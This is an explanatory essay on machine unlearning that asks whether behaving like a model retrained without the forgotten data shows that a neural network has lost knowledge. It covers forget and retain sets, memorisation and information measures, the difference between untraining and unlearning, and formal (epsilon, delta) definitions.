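# Is Behaving Like a Retrained Model Enough to Show That a Neural Network Has Lost Knowledge?

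## How data is removed from a trained network, and the argument for retraining as the test

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen training data, or what a neural network learned from them, from a trained network. The name goes back to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget data and everything derived from them "completely and quickly", according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually judge success by training a second network from scratch without the unwanted data and checking whether the altered network behaves like the retrained one. Such a match may not show that the knowledge is gone, because most of what a network computes between its input and its answer never appears in the answer.

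### One network and one class to forget

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, bird, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Suppose an engineer has trained a network to classify these images and must now make it forget airplanes.

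The network receives a photograph as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results on. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output, and the numbers it computes for a given photograph are its representation of that photograph. The last layer turns the final representation into ten scores, one per class, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. Those probabilities are the output, and the class with the highest one is the network's answer. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole thing as

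$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\phi(x)$ its representation in the last hidden layer, $W$ the weights of the last layer and $b$ a constant added to each score. A user sees only what comes out of $f$. The representation $\phi(x)$ stays inside.

The weights start as random numbers. At each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of labelled photographs, computes a measure of error called the loss, $L$, and moves every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of a trained network and usually runs for a shorter time and on different data.

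No single weight stores what the network learned from the airplane photographs. Each training step builds on all the earlier ones, so one batch of these photographs affects every later update. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, Shrishak's (2025) expert report for the European Data Protection Board, describes this difficulty. Deleting the image files from the disk therefore does not change the network.

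The 5,000 airplane photographs in the training data are the forget set, and the other 45,000 photographs are the retain set. The original model is the network trained on all 50,000. The retrained model, which some papers call the oracle, is a fresh network of the same design trained on the retain set alone. The unlearned model is the original model after the engineer has altered it to remove the forget set's effect.

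### Who wants data removed, and what retraining costs

Privacy law first motivated research on removing data from trained networks. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) gives people a right to the erasure of personal data about them. The French data protection authority, CNIL, holds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that this right can apply to the model itself, as well as the training files, if personal data can be extracted from the model.

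Other motives for removing data came later. Triantafillou and colleagues mention copyrighted text, such as the Harry Potter books, and knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers may also discover that some of their data were mislabelled or tampered with. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that even a small amount of such data can spoil a network's behaviour on new inputs. A method suited to removing a person's records may not suit removing a novel or a dangerous skill.

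Retraining looks like the obvious remedy for all of them. Shrishak describes it as a method that implements the right to erasure effectively and works well for small models, and CNIL ranks it as the most effective technique. The expense is trivial for a CIFAR-10 classifier but not for a large language model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. That was a tenth of its research computing bill, but it is the relevant part because retraining repeats the final run and not the experiments before it. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the emissions from training Grok 4, xAI's language model, at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about what 17,000 cars emit in a year.

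Nobody will pay that much to retrain a model each time one person asks for deletion. CNIL accepts that a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure from a large language model because retraining costs too much. Retraining also requires the training data, which developers don't always still have.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

There are two ways to avoid full retraining. One, exact unlearning, arranges the original training so that less of it has to be repeated. The best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, trains a network on each and combines their answers. When someone asks for a photograph to be deleted, the engineer retrains only the network whose shard held it. With ten shards of equal size, that is roughly a tenth of the work. The saving disappears if the airplanes are spread across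 all ten shards, so Shrishak suggests grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted. The engineer has to plan this before training begins, so it doesn't help with a network that already exists.

Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and adjusts its weights, aiming to come close to the retrained model at a small fraction of the cost. Most of the methods discussed below belong to three families:

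- Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the training rule, so that each step raises the loss on the forget set, often alongside ordinary training on the retain set to protect the other classes.
- Random labelling fine-tunes the network on the forget set with labels drawn at random, so that one airplane photograph carries the label "frog" and the next "truck".
- Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

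Distillation methods have different aims. *SMI* (2026), a paper on auditing unlearned models, describes a method called SCRUB, in which the teacher is the original model and the student learns to depart from its predictions on the forget set while staying close to them on the rest of the data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments on language models in which the teacher is the retrained model. A developer who already had a retrained model would not need to do this, but the experiment is valuable because it trains the student directly to match the retrained model, which other methods try to achieve indirectly.

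### The usual output tests

An output test looks only at a network's predictions. Retain accuracy is the share of correct answers on the material that the network should keep, and forget accuracy is the share on the material that it should lose. Papers differ on whether they use the training images themselves or fresh test images of the same classes. Gao and colleagues used test images, and for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

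| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.98% |
| Retrained | 94.74% | 0.00% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 92.85% | 0.00% |
| Random labels | 92.93% | 0.00% |
| Distillation (SCRUB) | 91.37% | 0.00% |

By this measure all three methods succeed, at a cost of two or three percentage points on the classes they should leave alone.

Zero is the right target here only because the retrained model also scores zero, since it never had an airplane to learn from. If the engineer had picked 5,000 photographs at random from all ten classes, the retrained model would still label most of them correctly, having learned about airplanes from the other airplanes. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that if the retrained model gets an example right, a successfully unlearned model should too. Low forget accuracy would then be a sign of damage.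 For this reason *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which describes a current set of tests, scores a method by the gap between its forget accuracy and the retrained model's.

The third common test is membership inference, which tries to guess from a model's responses whether an example was in its training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the simplest attack, used in *Learning with Unlearning*, guesses that any example above a chosen confidence threshold was in the training data. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a finer attack, which compares the model's probability for the correct label with the average from four reference models trained without the forget set. If an attack is tested on equal numbers of forgotten and never-used examples and is right no more than 50% of the time, it cannot tell the two groups apart. *Learning with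 Unlearning* warns that a chance-level result does not prove success. Shrishak gives one reason, which is that a well-built network may resist the attack even before unlearning, so a chance-level result afterwards would not show that unlearning worked.

None of these scores shows that a network behaves like the retrained model. Two networks can both be 93% accurate and make their mistakes on different photographs, and a forget accuracy of zero doesn't show which classes a network now assigns to the airplane photographs. *Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) examined this on CIFAR-10, using 100 models. It compared how unlearned networks and networks retrained without airplanes spread their probabilities for airplane photographs over the nine remaining classes. One of its unlearning methods closely reproduced the retrained networks' pattern. Another, which replaced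 the old airplane scores with random values, did not. Both methods remove "airplane" from the possible answers, so both have a forget accuracy of zero, and only the comparison with retraining distinguishes them.

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores an unlearned model by how far its probabilities on the forget set are from the retrained model's, and treats a small distance as "closer behavioral equivalence to retraining". Behavioural equivalence means that the two models' outputs agree, so a claim of equivalence needs to specify on which inputs they agree and how closely. This score compares the models only on the forget set, so they may still differ on other inputs.

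### The argument for the standard

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use a thought experiment to motivate treating the retrained model as the standard. They imagine that the digit 6 wants handwriting recognisers to forget it. The digit 9 has already made the same request, so recognisers now return nine scores instead of ten and give any image of a 9 a random label from 0 to 8. They ask whether this is enough, since the system might still contain information about the 9 and merely suppress it. The 6 wants a system that behaves as if it had never received an image of a 6, and retraining without those images produces such a system by construction.

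Goel and colleagues argue that a model trained only on the retain set cannot carry information specific to the forget set. They conclude that if an unlearning procedure produces models indistinguishable from models trained that way, its models cannot carry such information either.

Their version concerns whole models, weights included. So does that of Golatkar and colleagues, who wanted protection even against an attacker who can read the weights. Baumhauer and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, that only the outputs should look as if the network had never had the data. They gave a practical reason: how a network represents knowledge internally is hard to understand, so the stronger requirement may be out of reach. Most testing since then has looked at outputs. To get from outputs back to what the network has retained, the argument needs an extra premise, the second of these:

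1. The retrained model lacks the knowledge in question.
2. Networks that behave alike know the same things.
3. The unlearned model behaves like the retrained model.

Therefore, the unlearned model lacks the knowledge in question.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each has something solid behind it.

The first premise is supported by the fact that a network's initial weights are random and the retrained model never received an example from the forget set. The model may still handle some of the forgotten material, but it learned to do so from data that nobody asked to remove. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a collection of faces, where anyone can infer that the deleted pictures probably showed two eyes. Unlearning has to remove the additional information that the retain set could not have supplied. The premise is strongest when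 "the knowledge in question" means this additional information.

The second premise rests on how people usually find out what someone or something knows, which is by asking questions and looking at the answers. If two networks return the same probabilities for every possible input, no series of queries can extract something from one that it could not extract from the other. A defender can add that it would be strange to call a remaining difference knowledge if it has no effect on any answer.

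Whether the third premise holds has to be measured case by case. Baumhauer and colleagues show that a method can come close to matching a retrained model, at least in the average response to one forgotten class.

The defender must use "behave alike" in the same sense in the second and third premises, which creates a trade-off. If it means equal accuracy on a test set, the third premise is easy to establish, but the second then rests a large conclusion on a few percentages. If it means identical probabilities on every conceivable input, the second premise is as strong as it can be, but no finite set of tests can fully establish the third.

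The argument is only that matching the retrained model is sufficient to show that a network has lost the knowledge, not that it is necessary. Goel and colleagues point out that a network with freshly randomised weights holds nothing from the forget set but behaves nothing like the retrained model. A failure to match therefore does not prove that knowledge remains.

The following sections define more precisely what is to be removed and what counts as a match, then test each premise against theory and experiment.

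## What is to be removed: influence, information, knowledge or capability

The argument's first premise is that a retrained model lacks "the knowledge in question". That phrase can mean four things: the influence of particular training examples, information about those examples, knowledge of a fact or concept, or a capability. A network can lose one of these and keep another. If an engineer deletes 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 and trains a new network on the remaining images, the 500 deleted photographs have no influence on the new network, but it still recognises airplanes.

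### The influence of an example

The influence of some examples is the difference that training on them made. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put a number on this for a single example. Let $S$ be the training data, $x_i$ a photograph in it, $y_i$ its label and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same data without that photograph. The training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ involves chance, so $\mathcal{A}(S)$, the network it produces from $S$, differs from run to run. The memorisation score is

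$$\operatorname{mem}(x_i)=P\big(\mathcal{A}(S)\text{ labels }x_i\text{ as }y_i\big)-P\big(\mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})\text{ labels }x_i\text{ as }y_i\big)$$

Feldman's memorisation score for a photograph's label is the chance that the model answers correctly when the photograph was in its training data, minus the chance when it was not. Feldman counts the label as memorised if the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

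Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks with a given photograph and 100 without it, first for an ordinary airliner against a blue sky and then for a biplane from directly below. The results, invented for illustration, might be:

| Photograph | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.01 |
| Biplane | 97 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 0.75 |

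A network can learn to label the airliner from thousands of other photographs. Hardly any resemble the biplane, so most networks label it correctly only if they trained on it. Feldman argues that accurate learning requires this kind of memorisation when the data contain many rare types, because a learning algorithm can't tell from a single photograph whether it is a useful example of a rare type or an oddity.

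High scores are common in real data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that about 32% of the photographs in ImageNet scored 0.3 or more. Removing one photograph at a time would take millions of training runs even for a set of 50,000, and ImageNet is much larger. They instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and compared the networks trained with a given photograph to those trained without it.

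Training on one example can also affect a network's answers about other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues call this effect cross-influence. The engineer calculates it with the same formula but tests the networks on a different photograph. If 60 of 100 networks trained with the first biplane photograph recognise a second biplane, and 35 of 100 trained without the first photograph do so, the cross-influence is 0.25.

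The influence scores of individual examples do not add up to the influence of a whole set. Each airplane photograph might score close to zero because the other 4,999 make up for its absence, but Gao and colleagues' results showed that a network retrained without the whole class recognises none of them.

If a forget set barely affects a network's answers, the original model already matches one retrained without it. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that, without any unlearning, the original model was close to the retrained one for forget sets with low memorisation scores and far from it for those with high scores. In the low-scoring case, a behavioural match shows that the examples made little difference, but it can't show that the network has lost what it learned about their subject, because the network hasn't changed.

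*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises Feldman's score for measuring, in effect, whether a network can generalise to an example from the rest of the data. The scores did not correlate with a separate measure of memorisation, based on how well networks predict random labels. Dependence on the rest of the data is not a flaw in a measure of influence, which has to subtract what those data contribute. But it is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that the network stores nothing specific to the example.

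### Information about the examples

Golatkar and colleagues define information using Shannon's mutual information:

$$I(x;y)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. $I(x;y)$ is therefore the average amount by which learning $x$ changes the probability distribution of $y$. Here the two quantities are the network's weights, $w$, and the forget set, $D_f$. If the forget set were already known, the weights could provide no further information about it, so *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) treats it as an unknown random draw and the retain set, $D_r$, as known.

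Suppose the forget set is one medical record, and the only uncertainty is whether it says "diabetic", with even odds. If an attacker can read the answer off the weights with certainty, the weights carry one bit of information about the record. If the weights point to the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is, they carry about 0.53 bits, and at 50% they carry none.

The retrained model meets this standard by construction, with $I(D_f;w\mid D_r)=0$, because it never received the forget set. But if the retain set includes records of the patient's parents and siblings, whose risk of diabetes is related to hers, an outsider may still learn something about her from the retrained weights. $I(D_f;w)$ can therefore be above zero even though the conditional quantity is zero. Someone who wants her record's contribution undone needs only the conditional quantity to be zero, but someone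 worried about exposure has reason to care about the unconditional one, because most attackers do not have the training data.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a similar distinction without the mathematics. They separate observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which is not in the data but which someone can derive or elicit from the trained model. In their example, the data mention that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and, separately, that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The latent information is that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. An engineer can find and delete a sentence but has no comparable way to find everything that follows from the sentences that remain.

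### Knowledge and capability

Philosophers disagree about what knowing is, but Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, offer a working definition for AI systems. A system knows something if and only if it has encoded it in a way that lets the system retrieve, reproduce or act on it under appropriate conditions. This does not require beliefs or any other mental state. They also hold that knowledge, unlike information, must be true, so a network can hold information about a mistaken diagnosis but cannot know it.

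The definition doesn't mention training examples. One fact may appear in thousands of documents, or follow from several that never state it. It can also be unclear how much the model must forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of their adaptations.

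A capability is broader than any one fact. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as performance over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\;p\sim \mathcal{P}}\,[\,m(\mathcal{M};q,p)\,]\geq\tau$$

where $m$ scores the answers of model $\mathcal{M}$ and $\tau$ is a baseline. The average must stay significantly above the baseline and survive small changes in wording. A model that can recite the solution to one equation may know a fact, while one that solves most equations of that type has a capability.

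Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later remove them. The altered model might refuse every problem in that collection but still be better at mathematics in general than if it had never seen the solutions. Comparing it with a model retrained without them would reveal this, provided that the test included new problems. If the retrained model lacks the extra skill, the altered model should lack it too.

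### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the literature uses "unlearning" for two problems, which they call untraining and unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data and $S$ the forget set. Untraining aims for a model indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$, the model retrained without $S$. Unlearning treats $S$ as a sample of a concept or behaviour and aims for a model indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is all the examples in $D$ that show that concept or behaviour. The unlearning method may receive only $S$. Because training involves chance, both definitions compare the distributions of models that repeated runs would produce.

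They illustrate this with a dataset of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set, and everything else right.

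Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when the forget set contains every example of the concept, as when an engineer removes all 5,000 airplanes from CIFAR-10. If the forget set contained only 500 typical airplanes, untraining would require almost no change, but unlearning would require the network to stop recognising airplanes altogether.

Confusing the goals leads to bad tests. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference suits untraining but not unlearning, because a model could pass that test on the forget set and still retain the dangerous behaviour those examples represent. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the engineer had found only some of the corrupted examples.

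They acknowledge that their definition of unlearning applies only when $S^{\text{full}}$ is well defined, which it is not for some capabilities. For example, an image classifier can learn to detect edges from many different photographs, so there is no natural subset to leave out when retraining.

### The dispute over the word

One objection to the new terms is that researchers already speak of "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that nobody has defined these labels clearly enough to tell whether they describe the procedure or its result. Deleting the same kind of data may change nothing, change one answer or remove a whole concept, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" covers all three. Another objection is that new terms are unnecessary if each paper states its problem clearly. Triantafillou and colleagues grant that coordinating a large field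 is hard, but they expect shared definitions to help researchers choose suitable tests and use one another's findings.

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yoon and colleagues instead propose reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Methods that make a model refuse, give a substitute answer or become less likely to produce certain text would go by other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment.

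Their main complaint is that many papers state equivalence to retraining as their goal but test only whether the model fails to answer. Among the common benchmarks for language models, TOFU was designed to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, while WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, treats lower accuracy as success. A model that refuses every question can do well on a test of non-disclosure even if a retrained model would have tried to answer.

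Yoon and colleagues also consider whether the retrained model is the right reference. It might still answer from other documents in the retain set, or invent an answer because it lacks the relevant evidence. They reply that both results are consistent with removing a dataset's influence. Anyone who wants the model never to answer has a different goal, which needs its own name and test. This is a good defence of retraining as the reference for influence, but in making it they also concede that matching the retrained model may not achieve other goals.

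### Three modes of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues classify forgetting by how thorough it is. In the strongest mode, a system never knew something, or has forgotten it so exactly that it might as well never have known it. In a weaker mode, it knew something and has forgotten it imperfectly. In the weakest, it still knows but does not act on the knowledge, which they regard as suppression rather than true forgetting.

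Aslam and colleagues' example of never knowing is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI retrained after removing much of the explicit material from its data, but not the works of artists who had objected to having their work used. Aslam and colleagues conclude that exact removal was possible and that the company chose where to apply it. For imperfect forgetting, they imagine Dorian, a man whom a language model links to false allegations of fraud. An approximate method weakens the link but may leave traces. Their example of suppression is GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which used a filter to block exact copies of public code while the underlying model kept the patterns it had learned.

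Yoon and colleagues argue that suppression can wrong someone even if the filter never fails. Citizens can object to a state having detailed records of their movements even if it is certain that nobody will use them. If this analogy holds for neural networks, no test of outputs can settle whether a person's demand has been met. Yoon and colleagues concede that in many deployments the main risk is exposure, and that a model that reliably withholds the material may then be good enough.

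### One patient's record

Suppose a language model's training data included a hospital record stating that a particular woman has diabetes, and she asks for the record to be removed. If the goal is to remove the record's influence, the natural reference is a model retrained without it, because that is by definition what the original model would have been without the record. If her case is typical, the retrained model's answers may hardly differ from the original's. Removing the record of a patient with a rare disease could change the answers much more.

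Even here, someone has to decide what counts as her data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete a person's photographs should cover family pictures or pictures with the person in the background. The same problem arises with a brother's record that mentions her diabetes.

The retrained model is a less obvious reference if she wants nobody to learn her diagnosis from the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a retrained model public facts about a person, such as an address and demographic details. The model correctly infers something about that person's health from patterns in similar people's data. Such an inference about her may not wrong her if her complaint was that the hospital used her record without consent, but if she objected to exposure, an unlearned model that perfectly matched the retrained one would still expose her. She has no reason to want the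 model to lose the capability of recognising diabetes from symptoms, and other patients may depend on it.

### How to make a pathogen

Suppose a developer wants a language model to be unable to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The influence of any single document is irrelevant to that goal. The developer could delete one paper on virus design and retrain the model. The retrained model would be a definite reference, but it might be just as dangerous if other papers contain the same information.

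Some of the relevant information comes in separate pieces that a developer can find and delete, such as Bogen and colleagues' example of the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But much of it can't be separated this way. They note that high-school chemistry contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would go too far. Biology presents the same difficulty. To specify $S^{\text{full}}$, the developer has to decide how much legitimate science to remove, and each decision produces a different retrained model. Removing too little may leave the knowledge in place, while removing too much may make the model useless to medical researchers.

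The capability also depends on the person using the model. Retraining the model without a paper does not stop a user from pasting that paper into the prompt and asking for an explanation. It also does not stop a user who already has most of a procedure from getting help with a single harmless-looking step.

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability wants it gone whether or not a retrained model would have it. If the retrained model could still help with the dangerous task, matching it would be a failure, and performing worse than it on these questions would be an improvement. The first premise holds by construction when the target is the influence of a specified set of documents. When the target is a dangerous capability, the premise holds only if the developer has left out enough documents for the retrained model to lack that capability.

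## What it means to behave like a retrained model

The second and third premises of the argument both concern networks that behave alike. Researchers use that phrase for at least five kinds of agreement, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Standard | What must agree | Between |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | Shares of correct answers on the forget and retain sets | Two networks |
| Similar outputs on a test set | Probabilities for a fixed list of inputs | Two networks |
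| Identical outputs | Probabilities for every possible input | Two networks |
| Equal output distributions | How often repeated runs produce each pattern of outputs | Two procedures |
| Equal weight distributions | How often repeated runs produce each setting of the weights | Two procedures |

### One unlearned network against one retrained network

Studies of classifiers have commonly compared accuracy on the retain, forget and test data, according to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). *Learning with Unlearning* still uses the gap in forget accuracy as its primary score.

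Matching a retrained model's average accuracy can hide errors on individual photographs that cancel out. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues explain in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) how gradient ascent produces these errors. The method should stop raising the loss on a forgotten photograph once the loss reaches the level it would have in a retrained model. But the engineer doesn't know that level, and different photographs reach it at different times. When the average looks right, the loss may be too low on some photographs and too high on others.

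Goel and colleagues proved a more extreme result for data they constructed. Two networks can be arbitrarily close in both weights and test accuracy, yet slight, deliberate changes to the inputs almost always fool one and almost never fool the other. The proof uses simple linear networks and made-up data, so it doesn't show that real unlearned models differ this much.

A closer comparison looks at the probabilities themselves. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the distance between an unlearned model $\theta_u$ and a retrained model $\theta_r$ on $m$ test inputs as

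$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

For each input, we square the difference between the two models' predictions for each class and add up the squares. The average of these sums over the inputs is $d$. Retrain equivalence holds if $d$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the unlearned model gives an airplane photograph a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "ship", while the retrained model gives 0.5 for each. The squared distance is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. If every test photograph has this squared distance, $d$ is 0.02. But $d$ is also 0.02 if the models give identical probabilities on 99 photographs out of 100 and, on the last one, the unlearned model gives "bird" a probability of 1 while the retrained model gives "ship" a probability of 1. A small average can therefore include a large difference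 on one person's record.

Other measures of distance also depend on the chosen test inputs. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for comparing image-unlearning methods, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the two. The divergence is zero if the outputs are identical on the chosen samples and one if they are completely different.

Requiring identical outputs on every input would remove the dependence on a test set, but there are too many possible inputs to check by querying a network. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Retrained networks would also fail this requirement, because two networks retrained on the same data from different random starting weights do not give identical outputs.

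### Many runs of unlearning against many runs of retraining

Retraining involves chance, so the more demanding standards compare procedures over many runs. Suppose an engineer retrains 100 networks without airplanes, and 20 of them label a particular airplane photograph "ship". If the engineer then repeats the original training and the unlearning many times, a good unlearning procedure should also produce networks that label the photograph "ship" about 20% of the time.

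The ranking in the table is not strict here. A procedure that always reproduced the outputs of one particular retrained network would match that network but not the distribution of retrained networks' outputs, because outputs vary between retraining runs.

The usual formal definition is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, which researchers adapted from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Let $w_r$ be the weights from one run of retraining, and $w_u$ the weights from one run of training on everything and then unlearning. As Triantafillou and colleagues state it, the definition requires that for every set $R$ of possible weight settings,

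$$\Pr[w_u\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[w_r\in R]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[w_r\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[w_u\in R]+\delta$$

The inequalities must hold for any training data and any forget set. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are equal and the unlearning is exact.

Let $R$ be the set of all weight settings that make the network label the photograph "ship", and suppose retraining produces one of them with probability 0.20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so the probability after unlearning must lie between $0.20/1.105\approx0.181$ and $0.20\times1.105\approx0.221$. Raising $\delta$ to 0.01 widens the range to about 0.172–0.231. It also allows an event that never happens under retraining to happen after unlearning with a probability of up to 1%, which $\delta=0$ forbids.

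The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. Suppose an observer receives one network, equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and must guess which it is. If $\delta=0$, the observer can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, which is 52.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 99.3% at $\varepsilon=5$.

The same inequalities can apply to outputs. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, note that some definitions include a "publish" function, which turns the weights into whatever an outsider will see. If the developer publishes only predictions, $R$ becomes a set of predictions, and the definition does not constrain how similar the weights are.

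### Why equal weight distributions protect against every test

Golatkar and colleagues define a readout function as anything an attacker might compute from a network's weights. This includes the network's confidence on one photograph, the time it takes to fine-tune the network on a set of photographs, and a probe trained on a hidden layer.

Golatkar and colleagues count a procedure as successful against a given readout if some other procedure, which never uses the forget set, would produce the same distribution of results. That second procedure serves as a certificate of forgetting. If it could use the forget set, an engineer could leave the original model untouched and name "training on all the data" as the certificate. Replacing every network with the same blank one would also pass this test, so they separately require the network to stay accurate on the retain set.

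Nobody knows in advance which readout an attacker will choose. Equal weight distributions solve this problem by what information theorists call a data-processing argument:

1. Take any readout $g$ and any set of results, such as "a probe on the last hidden layer recognises at least 80% of airplanes".
2. Some weight settings lead to a result in that set and others do not. Let $R$ be the settings that do.
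3. The probability that an unlearned network gives such a result is the probability that its weights fall in $R$. The same is true of a retrained network.
4. If the two weight distributions are equal, they give $R$ the same probability, so the result is equally likely for both networks.

Step 1 places no restriction on $g$, so the conclusion covers tests that nobody has invented yet. It also covers further training. Fine-tuning adds randomness, such as the order of the photographs, but that randomness does not depend on which procedure produced the starting weights. If the weight distributions are only close, the inequalities for $R$ still carry over to the readout with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

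Equal outputs give much narrower protection. They cover every readout that an observer can compute from outputs alone, including accuracy, membership inference from predictions, and even training a student network to imitate the answers. They do not cover probes or fine-tuning, which use the weights. *Forgetting Outside the Box* expresses the difference as a chain of inequalities:

$$I\big(y;f_w(\mathbf{x})\big)\le I\big(D_f;f_w(\mathbf{x})\big)\le I\big(D_f;w\big)$$

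Here $w$ is the weights after unlearning, $f_w(\mathbf{x})$ is the outputs for a list of queries, and $y$ is some fact about the forget set that an attacker wants. The outputs cannot give the attacker more information about $y$ than they contain about the forget set, and they cannot contain more information about the forget set than the weights do. These bounds allow the outputs to contain no information about the forget set even when the weights contain a lot.

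The gap arises because many weight settings give the same outputs. Suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then multiplies the result by $b$. The output is $6x$ both when $a=2$ and $b=3$ and when $a=1$ and $b=6$, so no query can distinguish the two networks. But for the input 1, the hidden unit's value is 2 in the first network and 1 in the second. If each network then takes one training step of size 0.1 on that input, with a target of 5 and half the squared error as the loss, the first network's output becomes 4.76 and the second's becomes 2.36.

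This difference may have nothing to do with the forgotten data, since two networks can end up with different weights just because they started with different ones. It is evidence about the forget set only if networks that were once trained on that set differ systematically from networks that were not. Detecting a systematic difference requires comparing distributions over many runs, not just one pair of networks.

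*Forgetting Outside the Box* also warns against treating similar outputs as nearly equivalent to equal ones. Its limit on what an attacker can learn from a query depends on the gap between the two models' outputs relative to how much the reference model's output normally varies. Even a small gap can therefore be revealing if the reference output hardly varies, and an attacker can look for such queries.

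Even if unlearning produces the same distribution of weights as retraining, it protects the deleted data only from observers who have just the final network. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) mentions attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning to infer or reconstruct the deleted examples. An attacker who kept a copy of the original model could try the same comparison with a retrained model. Which observers a developer should worry about depends on why the data had to be deleted.

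### Testing the formal definition

Nobody can directly compare two distributions over millions or billions of weights, so, as Georgiev and colleagues explain, researchers look at outputs and test consequences of the definition instead. Baluta and colleagues show why such tests can refute a claim of $\varepsilon$-unlearning, the version with $\delta=0$. For any readout with values between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of its average values under the two procedures, larger over smaller. If 20% of retrained networks and 40% of unlearned ones label a photograph "ship", $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.4/0.2)\approx0.69$. Equal percentages would give a lower limit of zero, which rules out no value of $\varepsilon$.

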